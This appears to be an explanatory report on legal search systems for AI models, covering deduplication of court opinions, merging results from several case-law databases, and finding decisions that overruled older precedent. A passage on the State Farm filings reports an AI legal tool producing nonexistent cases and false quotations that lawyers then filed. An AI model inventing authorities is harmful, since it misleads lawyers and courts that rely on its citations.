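A withdrawn opinion and its replacement are easy to merge by mistake. In *United States v. Burrage* (2014), the Eighth Circuit vacated and replaced a decision that the same panel had issued a month earlier, without explaining why. A panel ruling and the en banc ruling that supersedes it are also easy to merge, because they share their parties, facts and often their docket number. They are usually issued months apart, so a rule that merges only decisions issued within 15 days of each other would keep them separate, but matching by docket number alone would not.

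A dissent recounts the same facts as the majority opinion but argues for a different result and is not binding. One lawsuit can also produce two appeals, for example over an injunction and later over damages. Both decisions may be good law on different questions.

Such texts can be grouped without harm if each keeps its own label. CourtListener does this with majority opinions and dissents that a court has posted as separate files, according to Free Law Project's *Opinion Cluster Redirections*. Content is lost when a system treats the grouped texts as interchangeable and keeps only one.

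Suppose the Connecticut Appellate Court had issued its 2009 decision twice. In March it held that any notice is enough as long as it reaches the landlord. The landlord asked the court to reconsider, and in June the court withdrew that opinion and issued the one that requires a letter. Each version has 8,000 words, of which 7,600 are the same. The other 400 are in two passages, one stating the rule and one stating the outcome.

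With shingles of five words, each version has about 8,000 shingles and shares about 7,600 of them with the other:

J = 7,600 ÷ (7,600 + 400 + 400) = 0.905

A threshold of 0.8 would merge the two versions. If the software keeps only the one it loaded first, the rule about the letter disappears from the database. The tenant's lawyer may then receive an answer that names the right court but states a rule the court has abandoned, which is worse than receiving no answer.

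Raising the threshold to 0.95 would keep the versions apart, but the software would also leave some genuine copies in the database. For example, scanning software might misread one word in every hundred of the June opinion. Each of the 80 errors changes five shingles, so 400 shingles differ and J is again 0.905. No threshold can separate this harmless copy from the withdrawn opinion, because the score measures how much of the text changed, not which part.

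A word-by-word comparison would immediately show 80 scattered errors in one case and two rewritten passages in the other. In *Detecting Judicial Corrections* (2014), Free Law Project said it aimed to detect and display such changes automatically. It observed that revisions are often trivial but can completely change the meaning of part of an opinion.

Removing only identical chunks is safer, but it can leave a withdrawn rule in the index. If two versions of a decision have 40 chunks each and share 38, the index keeps 42, including the rules from both versions, and nothing in the text shows which one the court withdrew. Removing an identical chunk can also lose information about its source. When a trial court copies a paragraph from an appellate decision, the words are the same but only the appellate decision is binding, so the system needs to record every decision in which the chunk occurs.

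### Maximal marginal relevance

The filters described so far clean the database before anyone asks a question. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a method from 1998, works on the search results instead. It builds the list one chunk at a time and penalises each candidate for its resemblance to the chunks already chosen. In the form given by *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025), the next chunk is the candidate *i* with the highest value of:

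α × rᵢ − (1 − α) × max cos(i, j)

Here rᵢ is the candidate's relevance to the question, and the last term is its highest cosine similarity to any chunk *j* already on the list. The constant α sets the balance between the two, and α = 1 ranks chunks by relevance alone.

Suppose α is 0.5 and the first choice is a chunk from the 2023 Hartford decision. The remaining candidates might score as follows:

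| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to first choice | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the 2023 decision | 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.02 |
| Massachusetts decision | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.025 |
| 2009 decision | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Decision about a broken lift | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The formula moves the Massachusetts decision above the copy, as intended. But it puts the barely relevant decision about a lift first and the controlling 2009 decision last, because the 2009 decision resembles the first choice more than it resembles the question. MMR favors any difference between decisions, whether or not that difference matters in law.

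### When variety helps the search

In *Finding the Right Balance*, Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026) tested when such methods are worth using. They took 7,405 questions that each needed two Wikipedia passages, and had the software choose five passages from a pool of about 100. They then added copies of passages with the sentences reordered, keeping the pool the same size. To make the test harsh, they made half of the copies from the passages that the question needed.

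In the clean pools, MMR and similar methods generally found fewer of the needed passages than an ordinary ranking. They did better once the share of near-duplicate pairs in the pool passed a threshold somewhere between 0.12% and 0.30%. In a pool of 100 passages, which contains 4,950 pairs, that threshold is only 6 to 15 pairs. Four copies of a decision with three matching chunks each would produce 18 near-duplicate pairs.

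The researchers propose using MMR only when the top results contain too few distinct documents. Their rule estimates how many there are, from 1 if all the results are copies to *k* if all are unrelated, and the system diversifies if that estimate is lower than the number of pieces of evidence the question requires. This works well when the required number is known, but nobody can say in advance how many authorities a legal question requires. The Hartford question might require only one, the 2009 decision. The rule would then never diversify, even if copies of the wrong decision filled the whole list.

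In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) used legal text, but it consisted of federal statutes from the United States Code rather than case law. They had language models split passages into single facts, mark where the same fact appeared elsewhere, and write questions that required one to four facts. Any passage with the right fact counted as correct. With one of the best embedding models, the first ten results contained everything needed for 41% of the legal questions, compared with 89% of the Wikipedia questions. For questions that required four facts, the figures were 5% and 66%.

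Cho and Lee also tested the same model on company financial reports, which repeated far more facts than the statutes did. It did better on them, at 47%, so repetition may not be the main reason for its lower score on the statutes. The statutes had the highest average similarity between passages, and Cho and Lee conclude that lookalike passages cause most of the difficulty, whereas true repetition can help because retrieving any copy is enough. They base this on only three specialised collections and Wikipedia, but it fits the problem with MinHash and embedding filters, which tend to remove passages that look alike but differ in legal content.

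### Does repetition change the answer?

Copies that the filters miss could also influence the model that writes the answer. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested this with 1,900 questions about invented events, which no model could have known from training. They gave four fairly small models up to five documents, all supporting the correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 72.6% of the questions correctly with one document, 72.1% with five identical copies and 71.6% with five paraphrases, but 87.8% with five independently written documents. The other models showed a similar pattern.

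On this evidence, repeating documents seldom does harm but usually doesn't help. However, every set of documents in the experiment supported the answer, so the copies never displaced anything the model needed.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found a different result for yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. For 200 of these questions, the experiment gave four models up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answer. Paraphrases of a single document changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, and separate documents in 63% to 68%. When a model started with one document on each side, repetition had less effect.

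The Hartford question resembles Naphade's more than Ross and colleagues', because the decisions support different answers. If the model received four copies of the 2023 ruling and one of the 2009 decision, it might treat the repetition as agreement among courts. This is a guess based on experiments that did not use legal text.

Removing exact duplicates, at least, appears unlikely to harm the answer. Schelpe compared answers from four commercial models before and after removal. Five models judged the pairs of answers, with human review of those they considered materially different. Even where the filter removed 72% of the retrieved text, the upper estimate for materially different answers was below 5% for every model. Schelpe works for Corbenic AI and used the company's deduplication software, although any correct program would remove the same chunks. These tests did not use legal text either.

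### Adding court rank: Legal-R1

None of these methods takes account of which court issued a decision. Pang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Legal-R1*, add this to MMR in a research system for Chinese law. One model plans the searches, a second retrieves and condenses the material, and a third writes the answer. For court decisions, the system draws on 53,277 criminal judgments and gives each candidate a base score:

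base = α × relevance + (1 − α) × court rank

It then subtracts a penalty for resemblance to the judgments already chosen:

final score = base − β × highest similarity in sentence

Before scaling, the court rank is 1.1 for high courts, 1.05 for intermediate courts and 1.0 for the lowest courts, which issued 93% of the judgments. These differences are small, so a more relevant judgment from a lower court can still outrank one from a higher court.

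The system measures how similar two judgments are by comparing their punishments, not their text. It converts each punishment into points, roughly one per day in prison, with a large discount for suspended sentences. Two copies of a judgment have identical punishments and so receive the full penalty for similarity, but so do two unrelated cases that both ended in three years' imprisonment, even if they settle different points of law. The scale is also coarse. If it runs up to the 100,000 points assigned to the death penalty, fifteen years in prison and a suspended three-year term count as 95% alike.

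Legal-R1 averaged 60.3 points out of 100 on two Chinese legal benchmarks with its reranking stage, and 59.6 with ordinary hybrid search instead. When an untrained model did the planning, the reranking stage lowered the score from 55.9 to 54.7. The stage also reranks statutes, so these figures do not isolate the effect of court rank or of varied sentences.

A fixed rank would be even less suitable for the Hartford question. The highest court of Massachusetts would receive more points than the Connecticut Appellate Court, although only the Connecticut decision binds the judge in Hartford.

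## Why do databases return different cases, and what happens when their results are merged?

A lawyer who runs the same search in two legal databases usually gets different lists. One database may lack a decision that the other holds, or both may hold it but rank it differently. A system that searches both has to combine the lists, and a decision ranked first in one can be missing from the combined list.

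### What the collections hold

American courts mark some decisions for publication in the reporters, and these are generally the ones that set precedent. Unpublished decisions usually do not bind other courts, but many databases include them and lawyers still learn from them.

Westlaw and Lexis, the two oldest commercial databases, have the earliest coverage of federal trial court decisions. When *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (Mart, 2017) compared six databases, this coverage began in 1779 on Westlaw, in 1791 on Lexis, and between 1923 and 1933 on the four newer databases.

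Much of the open data comes from Harvard Law School. According to LawSites (2018), a blog on legal technology, Harvard scanned 39,796 books containing 6.4 million published cases dating from 1658 to 30 June 2018. Free Law Project added this collection to CourtListener in 2024. Lissner, in *All the Case Law*, puts CourtListener's total after the addition at nearly ten million decisions.

CourtListener holds more than 99.9% of published precedential U.S. decisions according to Free Law Project's *Case Law*, but more than 99% according to its *Legal Data Resources*. Out of 6.4 million cases, the first figure would leave up to 6,400 missing and the second up to 64,000. In 2024 Lissner announced plans to compare the open collections with those of for-profit systems, and called this the first comparison of its kind.

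Neither percentage covers unpublished decisions. A programmer can request these from CourtListener, but a search returns only published decisions by default, according to an older version of Free Law Project's instructions. In the Hartford example, an unpublished 2015 ruling that applied the letter rule would not bind the judge, but it would cite the 2009 decision and so lead a reader to it.

Harvard's scans contain nothing after June 2018, so a product built on them alone would lack more than eight years of law. CourtListener covers the later period with about 200 programs that copy new decisions from court websites almost as soon as they appear. Palin (2026), in *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law*, explains that these copies lack the official volume and page numbers, which don't exist until a publisher prints the decision. About 20 states avoid the problem by issuing neutral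 citations. For the rest, Free Law Project has begun scanning the printed reporters. By April 2026 it had scanned over 200,000 pages and aimed to reach 2.5 million by the autumn. It then plans to scan lower court, tribal and territorial decisions, many of which have never been online.

For recent years, the gaps in the open data are mostly missing citations rather than missing decisions. Without citations, it is harder to recognise that two databases hold the same case.

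A survey in LLRX (2023), an online journal on legal research, found that most newer research products did not say where their court decisions came from. Two that did, Descrybe and Midpage, named CourtListener, and the writer suspected that many others used it too. Products with different names may therefore search much the same collection.

### Mart's comparison of six databases

Differences in coverage explain little of what Mart found. Mart, who directed the law library at the University of Colorado, limited each search to published decisions from one part of the federal courts, such as a single district. All six databases had complete collections of these decisions from 1933 onward, and only two of the 3,000 results were older.

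Law students ran the same 50 searches, without quotation marks, in Casetext, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Lexis Advance, Ravel and Westlaw. A typical search was "job performance racial classification constitutional", limited to the federal trial court in Washington, DC. The students read the first ten results from each database and counted a case as relevant if a lawyer would probably set it aside for a closer look.

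Mart reported in the ABA Journal's *Results may vary in legal research databases* that, on average, 40% of the cases in a database's top ten results appeared in no other database's top ten. Another 25% appeared in two databases, 15% in three and 9.5% in four. When Lexis and Westlaw were compared, 28% of the cases in Lexis's top ten also appeared in Westlaw's.

Mart's publications are inconsistent about whether 7% is the share of cases found by all six databases or by at least five. The introduction to the 2017 study and the abstract of Mart (2017), in *Every Algorithm Has a POV*, give it as the share found by all six, while the ABA Journal article gives it as the share found by "five or six". In the study's results section, slightly less than 7% appear "in five databases and in six", which could mean either. The other shares leave 10.5% for five and six databases together. That total fits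 if all six found 7% and five found 3.5%, but if the 7% covers both groups, 3.5% of the results are unexplained. The arithmetic therefore favours all six, although Mart's later wording does not. The overlap is small in either case.

| Database | Relevant cases in top ten | Relevant cases in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | 67.0% | 77.6% |
| Lexis Advance | 57.0% | 64.4% |
| Fastcase | 44.7% | 49.2% |
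| Google Scholar | 44.6% | 46.0% |
| Ravel | 40.5% | 43.8% |
| Casetext | 39.7% | 45.0% |

The search engines used different criteria. Lexis factored in how close together the search terms were and how prominent the case was. Ravel gave weight to how often other cases had cited a decision, and Fastcase could return cases that lacked some of the search terms. One search, about facts that a jury must find before a judge can lengthen a sentence, returned 25 cases in one database and 1,730 in another. On Westlaw, a search of one Michigan court produced 2,920 cases if the user chose the court first, but only four if the user searched first and filtered afterwards.

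Results also changed over time within a single database. Mart searched for "right to receive information" in 2013 and again in 2016. Seven of Lexis's ten results were new the second time, although all seven cases had been in the database in 2013. Google Scholar returned the same cases in a different order.

The relevance figures are rough, because five students who judged the same results agreed only moderately (0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Mart also had no specialists to pick out the most important cases, so the study doesn't show how often a database missed the controlling authority.

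The data are from 2015, and the ABA Journal later noted that every provider had since changed its algorithms. Lexis also bought Ravel in 2017. The percentages are therefore out of date, but the ranking method still matters. In the Canadian test by Zhao and colleagues, recall differed about fourfold between configurations that searched the same documents.

### What an assistant sees through a connector

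A connector lets a general assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT search an outside database during a conversation. CourtListener's connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data and tools. It became available in Claude in May 2026 (Free Law Project, *CourtListener Is Now Available Inside Claude*, 2026) and in Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal in August.

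OpenAI followed on 17 September with Astra for Law, which combines its GPT-6 Astra model with settings and tools for legal work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026), legal software companies such as Harvey and Legora can build their own products on it. The launch included 26 new ChatGPT plugins from legal technology companies, but OpenAI named only four of them. Ambrogi (2026), in *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal*, compiled a partial list from the vendors' announcements. CourtListener, Descrybe and Clio's Vincent give access to the law itself. Most of the others connect to a firm's own contracts, documents or time records, so the number of plugins is a poor guide to how much case law an assistant can reach.

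The model searches the database through a set of tools. For CourtListener, these include keyword search, semantic search, a citation checker and a network of which cases cite which, according to Free Law Project's *Using the CourtListener MCP in Claude, ChatGPT, and Other AI Assistants*. The model writes a query and gets back a batch of results. The security company PromptArmor lists a separate tool called "get_more_results", so the model gets later results only if it calls that tool. Midpage's interface accepts exact phrases and proximity searches, and its examples use pages of 20 results.

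Each result may also include only a short extract. According to the older CourtListener instructions, the extract marks up to five matches, or gives the first 500 characters if the request contained no search terms. If a connector works the same way, the 2009 decision might appear as a case name and a few lines about a burst pipe. The model would have to open the opinion to find the two paragraphs about the letter.

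### The State Farm filings

A user may not know which database the tool searched. In August 2026, a Los Angeles law firm defending the insurer State Farm admitted that its pretrial motions in *Meni-Siliga v. A's Contractor*, a lawsuit over a fire-damaged house, cited nonexistent cases (Capriel, 2026, *State Farm Attys Admit Filing Motions Full Of AI Hallucinations*). CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* reports that the lawyer who had used AI confirmed seven citations to nonexistent cases across eight filings, along with wrong case titles and false quotations.

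The lawyer had used a legal AI tool called Irys. In a court filing, she said she had mistakenly believed that it was tied to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations internally. In the blog post *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa reports that Irys's current documentation describes a case search that runs on CourtListener and a separate citation checker. Brinsa adds that this does not establish which features the lawyer used or had available.

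These cases were invented, but the same mistaken belief would also hide missing cases, because a lawyer who thinks a tool has searched Westlaw has no reason to search it again. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a similar belief at another firm. In a dispute over an alleged house collapse, a junior lawyer had used AI to write a brief, while the senior lawyer believed the firm had recently acquired an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw.

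### First in one database, eleventh after merging

Suppose the tenant's lawyer in Hartford uses a tool that searches three databases, A, B and C, takes the first 100 results from each, merges them by reciprocal rank fusion and keeps the top ten. All three databases hold the 2009 decision. An editor at A filed it under a heading for notices by tenants, and A's search engine gives weight to such headings, so A ranks the decision first. B and C have only the text of the opinion, which is mostly about damages, and neither ranks it in the first 100.

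Differences in editorial material are a plausible reason for databases to return different cases. Mart suspected that Westlaw did best partly because its editors have classified cases by topic since the 1890s. Free Law Project removes publishers' editorial additions from its scans because publishers sometimes claim copyright in them.

Under the fusion formula, the 2009 decision scores 1/61, while any decision that ranks 61st or better in both B and C scores higher, at least 2/121. Ten such decisions would push it to eleventh place, and the model would never receive it. The 2023 Hartford decision and other cases about heating and text messages are probably among those ten, since any search engine can match them to the question. If the lawyer had searched only A, the controlling authority would have been the first result.

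The bar gets lower as the number of databases grows. A decision at rank *r* in each of *m* lists beats a decision that comes first in a single list whenever:

r < 61 × m − 60

This means rank 61 or better for two lists, 122 or better for three, and 305 or better for six. Each list in the example stops at 100, so every decision that appears in all three outranks the 2009 decision.

Even if B ranked the 2009 decision only 100th, the decision's score would rise to 0.0226, and a rival with the same rank in two lists would have to be 28th or better to beat it. If the formula's constant were 10 instead of 60, a rival would have to rank 11th or better in two lists to beat a decision that came first in one list and appeared in no other.

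Mart's figures give a rough idea of what might happen when results from real databases are merged. Six lists of ten contain 60 results. At the average rates, 24 of these are decisions that only one database found, and the other 36 are about 13 decisions that each appear more than once. Each of those 13 appears in at least two lists of ten, so it scores at least 2/70, or 0.0286. Ten of them would fill the merged list, and all 24 decisions found by a single database would drop out, including any that the database ranked first. Mart reports that 33% of Westlaw's results and 20% of Lexis's were both relevant and unique, so in an average search the merged list would lose about three relevant decisions from Westlaw and two from Lexis.

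Fusion also treats each list as separate evidence. If B and C are products that both run on CourtListener's data, they may rank the same decisions highly for the same reasons, and the formula counts their agreement twice.

Instead of merging results this way, an assistant can call several connectors in turn and give the model the first page from each. A decision at the top of one page is then hard to overlook. The loss occurs when software merges the lists by formula and shortens the combined list before the model sees it.

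### First in two databases and still lost

Agreement between databases protects a decision only if the system recognises the copies as one case. Suppose the Connecticut Supreme Court upheld the letter rule last month, in a case about a broken boiler, and databases A and B both rank the decision first. Merging the two lists should give it a score of 2/61, or 0.0328, which no other decision could beat.

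If the system fails to match the two copies, it has two records that score 1/61 each. Ten older decisions that rank 61st or better in both lists, and whose copies the system did match, each score at least 2/121, which is slightly more than 1/61, so they take all ten places. The two copies of the new decision come eleventh and twelfth and are left out, although either database alone would have shown the decision first.

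The harm comes from matching the copies of some decisions but not others. If the system matched no copies, every decision would count as two records, each with points from only one list, and the two copies of the new decision would tie for first place.

Recent decisions are the hardest to match across databases, and they are also the most likely to have changed the law. Copies of an older case are easy to match because they have the same printed citation in every database. A decision from last month may have a publisher's own identifier in one database and only a docket number in another, which copied it from the court's website. The system would then have to compare names, dates or texts, which can introduce errors.

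### When merging helps

Merging results from A and B can find decisions that A does not hold. It also helps with decisions that both databases rank in the middle. The table shows what happens to a controlling authority when a tool merges 100 results from each database and keeps ten. "Shared decisions" are those that the tool found in both lists and recognised as the same case.

| Position of the controlling authority | First ten results of A alone | Ten merged results |
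|---|---|---|
| First in A, not in B's list | included | lost if ten shared decisions rank 61st or better in both |
| Not held by A, first in B | missing | included if shared decisions leave room |
| 30th in both | missing | ahead of every decision found in only one list |
| First in both, copies not matched | included | lost if ten shared decisions rank 61st or better in both |

The outcome depends largely on how many shared decisions are candidates for the ten places. In Mart's data, the top tens of Lexis and Westlaw had about three cases in common. Merging just those two lists would have left about seven places for decisions that only one database found, enough for the first few from each. A lawyer who subscribed to one database would have gained the other's top results and lost only the lower part of their usual list. With six databases, shared decisions would have filled all ten places.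 Longer lists probably overlap more, so shared decisions could fill the ten places even with two databases if the tool takes 100 results from each, but Mart looked only at the first ten.

Fusion therefore works against one of the main reasons for adding a second database. A decision that only the second database holds gets points from only one source, so it ranks below every decision that does moderately well in both.

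Merging loses decisions only when the combined list is cut short. The top ten results from Lexis and the top ten from Westlaw together contained about 17 different decisions, so a merged list of 17 would have kept them all. If there is room for only ten, a tool can take the first result from each database, then the second from each, until the list is full. With three databases, this guarantees a place for the top three from each, and the 2009 decision would reach the model. However, a decision ranked 30th in every database, which fusion might have included, would be left out.

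## Why can the closest match be the wrong authority?

Even if a decision survives deduplication and merging, an overruled decision can displace it from the results. The ranking scores measure how well a text fits the question. They don't account for the court's level, where its rulings bind, or how later courts treated the decision.

Suppose the rule about the letter in the Hartford example has a longer history. In 1985 the Connecticut Appellate Court held, in a case about a broken furnace, that a tenant may give notice in any way that reaches the landlord. In 1996, in a dispute over a leaking roof, the court overruled that decision and required written notice. In 2009, in the burst pipe case, it overruled the 1996 decision and required a letter to the address in the lease. A text message would satisfy the 1985 rule, might satisfy the 1996 rule and would not satisfy the 2009 rule.

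In the simplified vectors used earlier, with one number for tenancies and one for heating, the question was (0.6, 0.8) and the 2009 decision scored 0.6. The 1985 decision concerns both subjects about equally, so its vector might be (0.7, 0.7), which would give it a similarity of 0.99 and rank it first. BM25 would probably rank it highly too, because it shares the question's words about heating. Neither score takes into account that the court has overruled the decision.

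Adding the court's name to each chunk helps a little, since a question that mentions Connecticut then matches chunks that mention it. But a Massachusetts opinion that discusses Connecticut law matches too. A fixed score for court rank, like the one in Legal-R1, can't separate the three decisions, because they all come from the same court. Sorting by date would put the 2009 decision above the two older ones, but also the trial court's 2023 ruling above all three.

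### Searching for the decision that governs

*Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) treats finding the governing authority as a separate search problem. An ordinary search looks for the *k* documents with the highest scores. Bacellar's goal is to find whatever now governs the subject of those documents, even if it scores low.

In this account, a document d′ supersedes an earlier document d, written d ⇝ d′, if both are of suitable types (a prior ruling and a later ruling, for example) and a rule links them through a shared subject, such as the same constitutional question. The relation is transitive. Since the 1996 decision supersedes the 1985 decision, and the 2009 decision supersedes the 1996 decision, the 2009 decision also supersedes the 1985 decision.

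The authority closure of a set A adds every document that supersedes a member of A:

cl(A) = A ∪ {d′ : d ⇝ d′ for some d in A}

The active frontier of a set S consists of the members that nothing else in S supersedes:

front(S) = {d in S : no d′ in S has d ⇝ d′}

If the first search finds only the 1985 decision, the closure contains all three decisions and the frontier of that closure contains only the one from 2009. A result set must then meet two conditions:

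1. It includes the whole active frontier of the closure of the first search's results.
2. For every superseded document in the set, it also includes at least one document that supersedes it.

| Result set | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | fails | fails |
| 1985 and 1996 | fails | fails |
| 1985 and 2009 | meets | meets |
| 2009 | meets | meets |
| 2009, plus an overruled decision on late fees without its successor | meets | fails |

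The third set passes without the 1996 decision because the 2009 decision also supersedes the 1985 one. Passing does not guarantee a correct answer, because the model still receives the 1985 decision and may rely on it. In a related experiment on software security, Bacellar used 159 questions about whether a flaw had been patched. A pipeline built on these ideas gave GPT-4o-mini the note announcing the patch for 97.5% of the questions, along with older warnings. The model still answered 16.4% of the questions by saying that there was no patch. Bacellar recommends removing superseded documents before the model writes its answer.

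The conditions also do not catch the original Hartford failure. Suppose the first search returns only the 2023 trial court ruling and the Massachusetts decision. No later decision has superseded either of them, so the closure adds nothing, and the two decisions meet both conditions without the 2009 decision. The supersession relation runs from older documents to newer ones, but the missing 2009 decision is older than the ruling that conflicts with it. Bacellar leaves how to combine time with court hierarchy as an open problem.

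Bacellar also proves that ranking by relevance alone can fail completely. In the proof, an old document matches the question best, and the document that supersedes it uses different words. As the collection gains more documents that resemble the old one but concern other subjects, the old document stays first and the superseding one falls below any fixed cut-off. A system that succeeds in every such case must therefore find the superseding document by something other than its similarity to the question. This is a worst case, and only testing can show how often real collections resemble it.

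### The test on Supreme Court overrulings

Bacellar's alternative first runs an ordinary search to find the old document, called the anchor. It then uses an identifier attached to the anchor to look up later documents on the same subject.

Bacellar tested this on 122 pairs of US Supreme Court decisions, 244 opinions in all, in which the later decision overruled the earlier one. The questions followed a pattern such as "Is *Plessy v. Ferguson* still good law and controlling precedent?" A search succeeded if it placed the overruling opinion among its first five results.

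| Method | Successes out of 122 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval | 21 | 0.172 | 0.115–0.249 |
| BM25 | 109 | 0.893 | 0.826–0.936 |
| Two-stage, BM25 first | 102 | 0.836 | 0.760–0.891 |
| Two-stage, dense retrieval first | 113 | 0.926 | 0.865–0.961 |

Dense retrieval found the old opinion for 113 of the questions, but it found the opinion that overruled it for only 21. A lawyer who asked whether a case was still good law would usually have received the case without the later opinion that overruled it.

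The result for BM25 depends on the wording of the questions. Each question named the old case, and an opinion that overrules a case normally cites it by name. The Hartford lawyer asks about heating and text messages and may never have heard of the 1985 decision. Bacellar's test on 250 invented rulings is closer to that situation. The first stage found the right old ruling for 31.2% of questions when they left out the parties' names, and for 100% when they included the surnames. BM25 on its own never placed the superseding ruling in the first five results, with or without names, presumably because the invented rulings do not cite each other as real ones do.

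The dense retrieval score of 0.172 comes from MiniLM, a small embedding model with 22 million parameters. Bacellar tested larger models only on the security documents, where the best of seven models put the right patch note in its first five results for 28.3% of questions. In one model family, the larger versions did worse. But all seven models are older than the best ones in the Canadian test by Zhao and colleagues, so current dense retrieval may score higher than 0.172 on court opinions.

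The two-stage method outperformed BM25 by four cases, but the confidence intervals overlap, and Bacellar acknowledges that the test is too small to establish a difference. With BM25 as its first stage, the method did worse than BM25 alone by seven cases.

The second stage was also easy. The test data gave both opinions in a pair the same identifier, so once the system had found the old opinion, the lookup could not fail. The score of 0.926 therefore measures how often dense retrieval can find a case from its name among 244 opinions. In a real database, somebody first has to link each overruled decision to the one that overruled it, which is what a citator does. Bacellar had no subscription to Shepard's and did not test it.

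The experiment suggests a simple precaution. After finding an old decision, an agent can run a keyword search for its name and read the later decisions that mention it. In the Hartford example, searching for the name of the 1985 case should lead to the 1996 decision, and searching for the name of the 1996 case should lead to the 2009 decision.

### Would a better embedding model help?

In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, de Martim argues that neither better embeddings nor additional retrieval stages can solve this problem, because a rule can lose its force while its text stays the same. For example, the wording of the presumption of innocence in Brazil's constitution has not changed since 1988. In 1991 the Supreme Federal Court held that the clause did not prevent a convicted person from going to prison after losing a first appeal. It reversed itself in 2009, returned to the earlier position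 in 2016 and reversed itself again in 2019. Any given embedding model, however good, would represent the clause identically throughout.

The cosine similarity of two opinions is also the same in either order, so a high score cannot show which one overruled the other. De Martim makes a similar point about statutes, where a sub-item depends on the clause that introduces it in a way that the clause does not depend on the sub-item.

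The argument is convincing for similarity scores, but the text of the later opinion usually shows that it overruled an earlier decision. Bacellar examined 82 extracts from overruling decisions and found words such as "overrule" or "abrogate" in 88% of them. None contained the phrases a lawyer would put in a question, such as "good law". A language model that reads the later opinion can therefore often recognise the overruling, provided that the system retrieves the opinion.

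The usual reply to de Martim is that a search system can use embeddings to find candidates and keep the legal facts in separate records, so it need not depend on similarity alone.

Metadata filters are the simplest form of this. If the tenant's lawyer restricts the search to Connecticut's appellate courts, the results no longer include the Massachusetts decision or the 2023 trial court ruling. The 2009 decision, which ranked twelfth in the original example, then moves to tenth or higher and into the model's input. But the filter would still include the overruled 1985 decision, because it comes from the right court. Removing everything before 2000 would exclude that decision, but it would also exclude every older decision that is still binding.

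A citation graph, which records which decisions cite which, can lead from the 1985 decision to the 1996 one. It also leads to every decision that merely mentions the 1985 case, so each citation still has to be interpreted. Citators do this and label each citation with the result. Even with these labels, removing an overruled decision from the results does not add the one that replaced it, so the system must also follow the link and fetch the later decision.

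De Martim's remedy is close to this reply. It would store each amendment or ruling as a record with its date, authority and legal effect. The language model would use a fixed set of functions, such as one that returns the version of a rule in force on a given date. De Martim objects to metadata that is stored but doesn't affect what the search returns. Letting a model write its own database queries is also risky, because a query can run without error and still lack the condition that excludes repealed law.

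Both sides want legal status to come from something other than similarity, so their disagreement is narrower than it first appears. How much of the law to put in event records remains open. De Martim accepts that lawyers would have to build and maintain the records, at considerable cost. Some changes are also hard to record because no court has declared them. A later decision may be incompatible with an earlier one without mentioning it, and de Martim would have the software flag such a conflict for a person to interpret. De Martim has not shown that full event records would work better than ordinary search combined with a good citator.

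### How citators label later decisions

Frank Shepard, a publishing salesman, created the first American citator in the 1870s, and Westlaw introduced KeyCite as a competitor in the 1990s, according to LexisNexis (2024). A citator records how each new opinion treats the cases it cites, such as whether the court followed, criticised or overruled them. For Shepard's, lawyers working as editors traced this by hand, according to the technology news site TechBuzz (2026). The citator labels the older case's record with the treatment and displays a warning if it is negative. It also provides parallel citations and lists other rulings in the same lawsuit, so a reader can see whether a higher court reversed the decision on appeal (Jenkins Law Library's *Federal Caselaw*).

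These labels require legal judgement, and the services often disagree. In 2018 Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, published a comparison of Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite. Hellyer started with 73 decisions published in January 1984 by the Ninth Circuit, a federal court of appeals, and collected 357 later citations to them that at least one citator had labelled negative. Hellyer then read the citing opinions to check the labels, according to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis*, a marketing page by a company that sells a rival citator.

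Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite all agreed on a negative label for only 53 of the 357 citations, or 15%. *Filevine Takes On Shepards and KeyCite* (Ambrogi, Legal Tech Monitor, 2026) gives failure rates of 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite. These rates count negative treatment that the citator omitted, labelled positive or neutral, or described with the wrong negative label. Hellyer concluded that the result of a check depends mainly on which citator the lawyer uses, a finding that Niedringhaus called stunning in *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019).

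The rates include milder forms of negative treatment, such as limiting a case, so they do not show that Shepard's overlooks a third of all overruled cases. A citator that misses one negative citation may also still flag the case because of another. The true rates could be higher, though, because the sample left out any negative treatment that all three services had missed. The study is also eight years old and covers one month of decisions from one court. LexisNexis published a newer comparison in November 2025, which favoured its own product, Shepard's, over KeyCite.

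More recently, John Rizner, who manages Filevine's citator, looked up negative treatment of *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel* in published opinions. Westlaw listed 28 such opinions and Lexis listed 13. Rizner estimated the overlap at about 41%, according to Legal Tech Monitor, which is consistent with 12 shared opinions out of 29 distinct opinions. If so, a lawyer using only Lexis would have missed 16 opinions, and a lawyer using only Westlaw would have missed one. This check is also weak evidence about either service in general, because it covers a single case chosen by a competitor.

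A research tool that relies on a citator inherits its errors. But when a later court names an old case and expressly overrules it, a citator has the great advantage of recording the overruling directly, which a similarity score cannot do.

### Bad law on one point only

Many decisions settle several questions, and a later court may overrule only one of the answers. *Roe v. Wade* (1973) held that the US Constitution protected a right to abortion and set different rules for each third of a pregnancy. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court discarded those rules but kept the right to an abortion before a fetus can survive outside the womb. *Roe* remained good law on that right until *Dobbs* overruled it in 2022.

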